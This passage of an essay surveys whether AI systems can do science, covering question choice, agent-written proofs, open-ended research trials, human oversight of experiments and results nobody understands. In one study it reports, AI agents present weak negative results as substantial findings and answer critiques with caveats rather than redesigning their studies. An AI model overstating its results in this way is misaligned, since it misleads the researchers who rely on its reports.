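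Neither measure depends on whether the result matters to anyone. Finding out whether a jar contains an odd or even number of beans also provides 1 bit. Krenn had more than 100 research group leaders rate AI-generated ideas and now has over 4,000 rated ideas, but still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Human scientists choose questions without being able to fully explain this either. A program might learn to predict scientists' ratings from examples, as students pick up their supervisors' taste.

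None of this shows that machines can never choose good questions. The hardest problem is that a question's importance depends partly on what people want. But people can tell a machine what they want, or it can try to infer this from what they have said and done.

### Original ideas in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that machines can have original ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. The hypothesis is that certain points of a function, called zeros, all lie on one line. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents, and proved that more than 66 percent of the zeros lie on the line, compared with the previous record of about 42 percent. Anthropic reported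 this partial result in August 2026.

In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started after hearing of progress he had made with a colleague. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into its coding tool.

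These results make it hard to argue that machines can't have original ideas. They are weaker evidence that machines can choose questions, because people picked both problems, and mathematicians had long agreed that both were important. A proof is also unusually easy to judge. Translating OpenAI's proof into a form that a computer could check, and checking it, took 17 hours and required no physical experiments, but a computer can't check in this way whether a drug prevents strokes.

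Gusev and Bernal Neira came closer to testing whether agents can choose questions. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, with papers and computing tools but no ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and much of the work appeared to be the kind of small advance that makes up most of science. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which remained untested. Agents can apparently find respectable questions in some theoretical subjects, although the researchers had not reviewed enough of the output to know how much of it was new.

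### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues got a less favourable result. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

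The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the human researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the studies. So the AI systems were fairly good at noticing faults in the research, but much worse at deciding how to respond to them.

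Two cases are little evidence of how often agents fail, since agents that succeeded 30 percent of the time would still fail twice in a row about half the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of the weaknesses, but newer models have since replaced both.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published more recent results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

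In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at tasks with easily verified results and at open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped run the study of the two papers, so their view is not independent of it. There is good evidence that the gap exists but less evidence that it is growing, because few researchers have repeatedly measured how well AI does at open-ended work.

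Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that AI can be worse at a task and still improve at it quickly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-verify tasks, and that it carries over to them some of what it learns from tasks that are easier to verify. He thinks a few abilities, including research taste (the sense of which questions are worth pursuing), may be improving more slowly than the rest, though probably still quickly.

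A plausible cause of the gap is that developers improve models by letting them attempt many tasks and rewarding success, which is harder when success takes long to measure. They can check a program in seconds, but may need ten years to find out whether a research direction was a good one. Past research could help, because it includes many choices whose outcomes are already known. Musslick and colleagues cite a language model trained on neuroscience papers that predicted the results of experiments better than human experts did. Automated laboratories could also help by making more scientific questions quick to check. Lila Sciences takes a partly similar approach, training its model with its own data and rewards for good reasoning. If a robot can test a hypothesis overnight, the model can learn the next day whether the hypothesis is true, though not whether it is important.

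Andrew Beam of Lila thinks intelligence limits great discoveries more than the number of experiments does. He told Scientific American that most Nobel Prizes in biology rewarded people who connected previously separate areas of the field, and that brute force will produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. If he is right, machines may be well suited to making such connections, because they can read far more papers than any person. King describes an early example from 1986, in which Don Swanson combined separate sets of papers on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome, but together the papers suggested a connection.

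Beam generalizes from famous successes, and his company sells AI for scientific reasoning. Freeman Dyson attributed almost three times as many scientific revolutions to new tools as to new concepts, which is evidence against Beam's claim. Both views can be right if inventing the right tool also takes intelligence.

### What people want from science

In *Automating science*, Konrad Hinsen (2026) argues that the case for automation depends on why people do science. Governments mostly fund science to support economic growth and policy decisions, while researchers do it largely out of curiosity. Society also needs people who can maintain existing knowledge by teaching it, re-examining it and judging how reliable it is. Much of what these people know is not in books, and Hinsen writes that if all chemists died, the chemistry literature would become unintelligible.

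Hinsen imagines a machine that does all future science and answers any question. People would trust it only if experts vouched for it, but after a few decades without human scientists there would be no experts left. The case for human work may be even stronger in subjects with few practical uses. He cites the astrophysicist David Hogg, who argues that the main value of astrophysics lies in maintaining a community of researchers, not in its findings.

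The argument is persuasive for astrophysics but much less so for medicine. A cancer patient wants a treatment that works and cares little who thought of it. Even in medicine, somebody has to be able to tell whether the machines are right, so scientists still need to be trained, but they don't need to do most of the experiments. The number they must do by hand to keep up their skills could be a small share of the total. If a million scientists each did 50 a year, that would be 50 million, and machines doing 5 billion would still do 99 percent of all experiments.

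Hinsen says that nobody proposes automating everything, and asks anyone who discusses automation to state where the boundary between people and machines would be. King's highest autonomy level, at which a system finds important problems and needs nobody in the discovery process, comes close to a proposal to automate everything.

King hopes that thousands of AI scientists will work together on single problems and study systems too complicated for people to investigate unaided. He considers AI the only feasible way to make science productive enough to deal with climate change, food shortages, drug-resistant infections, cancer and future pandemics. If he is right, keeping machines out of science would also harm people. But he acknowledges that people are still better at recognizing important questions and taking moral responsibility. He also warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific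 power, automate error and connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, so he wants strict rules and clear accountability.

### Responsibility for dangerous experiments

The case for human control is strongest when an experiment could hurt people who never agreed to it. Krenn and Champion give the example of a machine that accidentally discovers a biological weapon that is easy to make. Musslick and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether responsibility for such harm would fall on whoever built the system, whoever used it or whoever acted on its results. A laboratory can punish or dismiss a careless scientist, and a court can make her pay damages, but neither can make a program compensate the victims.

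But a person's approval alone does not make an experiment safe. Someone who had to approve all 1,000 experiments that Adam could start in a day would have less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift, and would probably soon approve them without thinking. People could more usefully approve kinds of experiment and set limits, for example on which organisms and chemicals the machines may combine. They could then spend a day on a rule that covers a million routine experiments, and review any experiment outside the rule individually.

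Musslick and colleagues describe a "paradox of automation", in which people step in less often as a system improves, but each intervention matters more. An error in a fast system can spread through many later results before anyone stops it. The people in charge therefore need considerable skill but have few chances to practise it.

Choosing the overall goals of research would take even less time. Krenn and Champion expect people to keep setting the main directions and dividing up the money, because these decisions involve ethics and the needs of society as well as science. A funding agency could do this with a few meetings a year. If people kept only this role, machines could do almost all the hours of work in science.

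### More findings than people can check

People may lose control of research simply because they cannot keep up with it. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to fully review what their agents wrote in a few weeks. They also report a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time by using AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Many of them may still save a lot of time overall, but they will have more to check if AI produces more.

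The strain is already visible at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. In October 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. The cap can protect moderators from a few very productive submitters, but it does not limit how many people submit.

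Machines can help people decide what to read. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, of which 200 are sound, and a scientist has time to check 50. If she picks at random, she will find about 10 sound ones. If an AI reviewer first approves 80 percent of the sound findings and 10 percent of the others, two thirds of the 240 approved findings are sound, and she will find about 33. She will still miss the other 127 sound findings that the reviewer approved and the 40 sound ones that it rejected. If the reviewer tends to reject unfamiliar ideas, those 40 may include the most original work.

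Musslick and colleagues suggest that journals could require a human author's critical assessment with every paper that an automated system produces. This would make authors responsible for what they submit and limit the number of papers to what people can assess. It would not limit the number of experiments in the same way, because people would need to assess only the conclusions. In Ginkgo's protein campaign, for example, GPT-5 used the results of thousands of mixtures to design the next ones, while readers of the final report needed to understand only a few recipes.

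Faster results can also make human attention more productive. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, told Scientific American that people lose interest when they wait three months for an answer, but stay engaged and ask different questions when answers come quickly.

### Whether a finding that nobody understands is science

Some results would be hard to understand even if people had plenty of time to study them. Krenn and two other physicists used AI to design instruments that detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. The AI found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than the ones people had developed over 20 to 30 years. Calculations confirm that the designs should work, but after half a year of analysis the physicists still did not understand the main idea behind them.

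Krenn and Champion use a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which says that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognize without exact calculation. For example, a person who understands gases knows that leaving a sealed bottle in the sun will raise the pressure inside, without calculating by how much. By this standard, nobody yet understands the new detectors.

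Whether such a result counts as science depends on which aim of science one has in mind. A design that works is a success if the aim is to predict and control nature. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. But the result is unfinished if the aim is to explain nature. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment, and think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

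Individual scientists already rely on many findings they do not understand, because nobody can master more than a few narrow subjects. As Hinsen points out, they trust experts in other fields. Relying on a finding that no human expert understands would be new. De Regt and Dieks's definition of understanding does not require the scientist to be human, so a machine could in principle understand such a finding.

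Krenn and Champion propose building AI teachers that would explain discoveries to people with diagrams, simpler examples and exercises, then test whether they can apply the idea to a new problem. Krenn's group has already done something similar in quantum physics. One of its early computer-designed experiments took weeks to understand. The group then wrote a program called Theseus, which represents such designs as simple graphs and removes the unnecessary parts, so physicists can usually see at once why a design works. They have since applied ideas from these designs to problems the program had not been asked to solve.

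Humans may not always be able to understand what machines discover. Krenn and Champion recall a Ted Chiang story in which human scientists have given up original research and only interpret the work of far more intelligent beings. Understanding also reduces the machines' work, because an engineer who knows why a detector works can predict which changes will ruin it instead of having to simulate or test every one.
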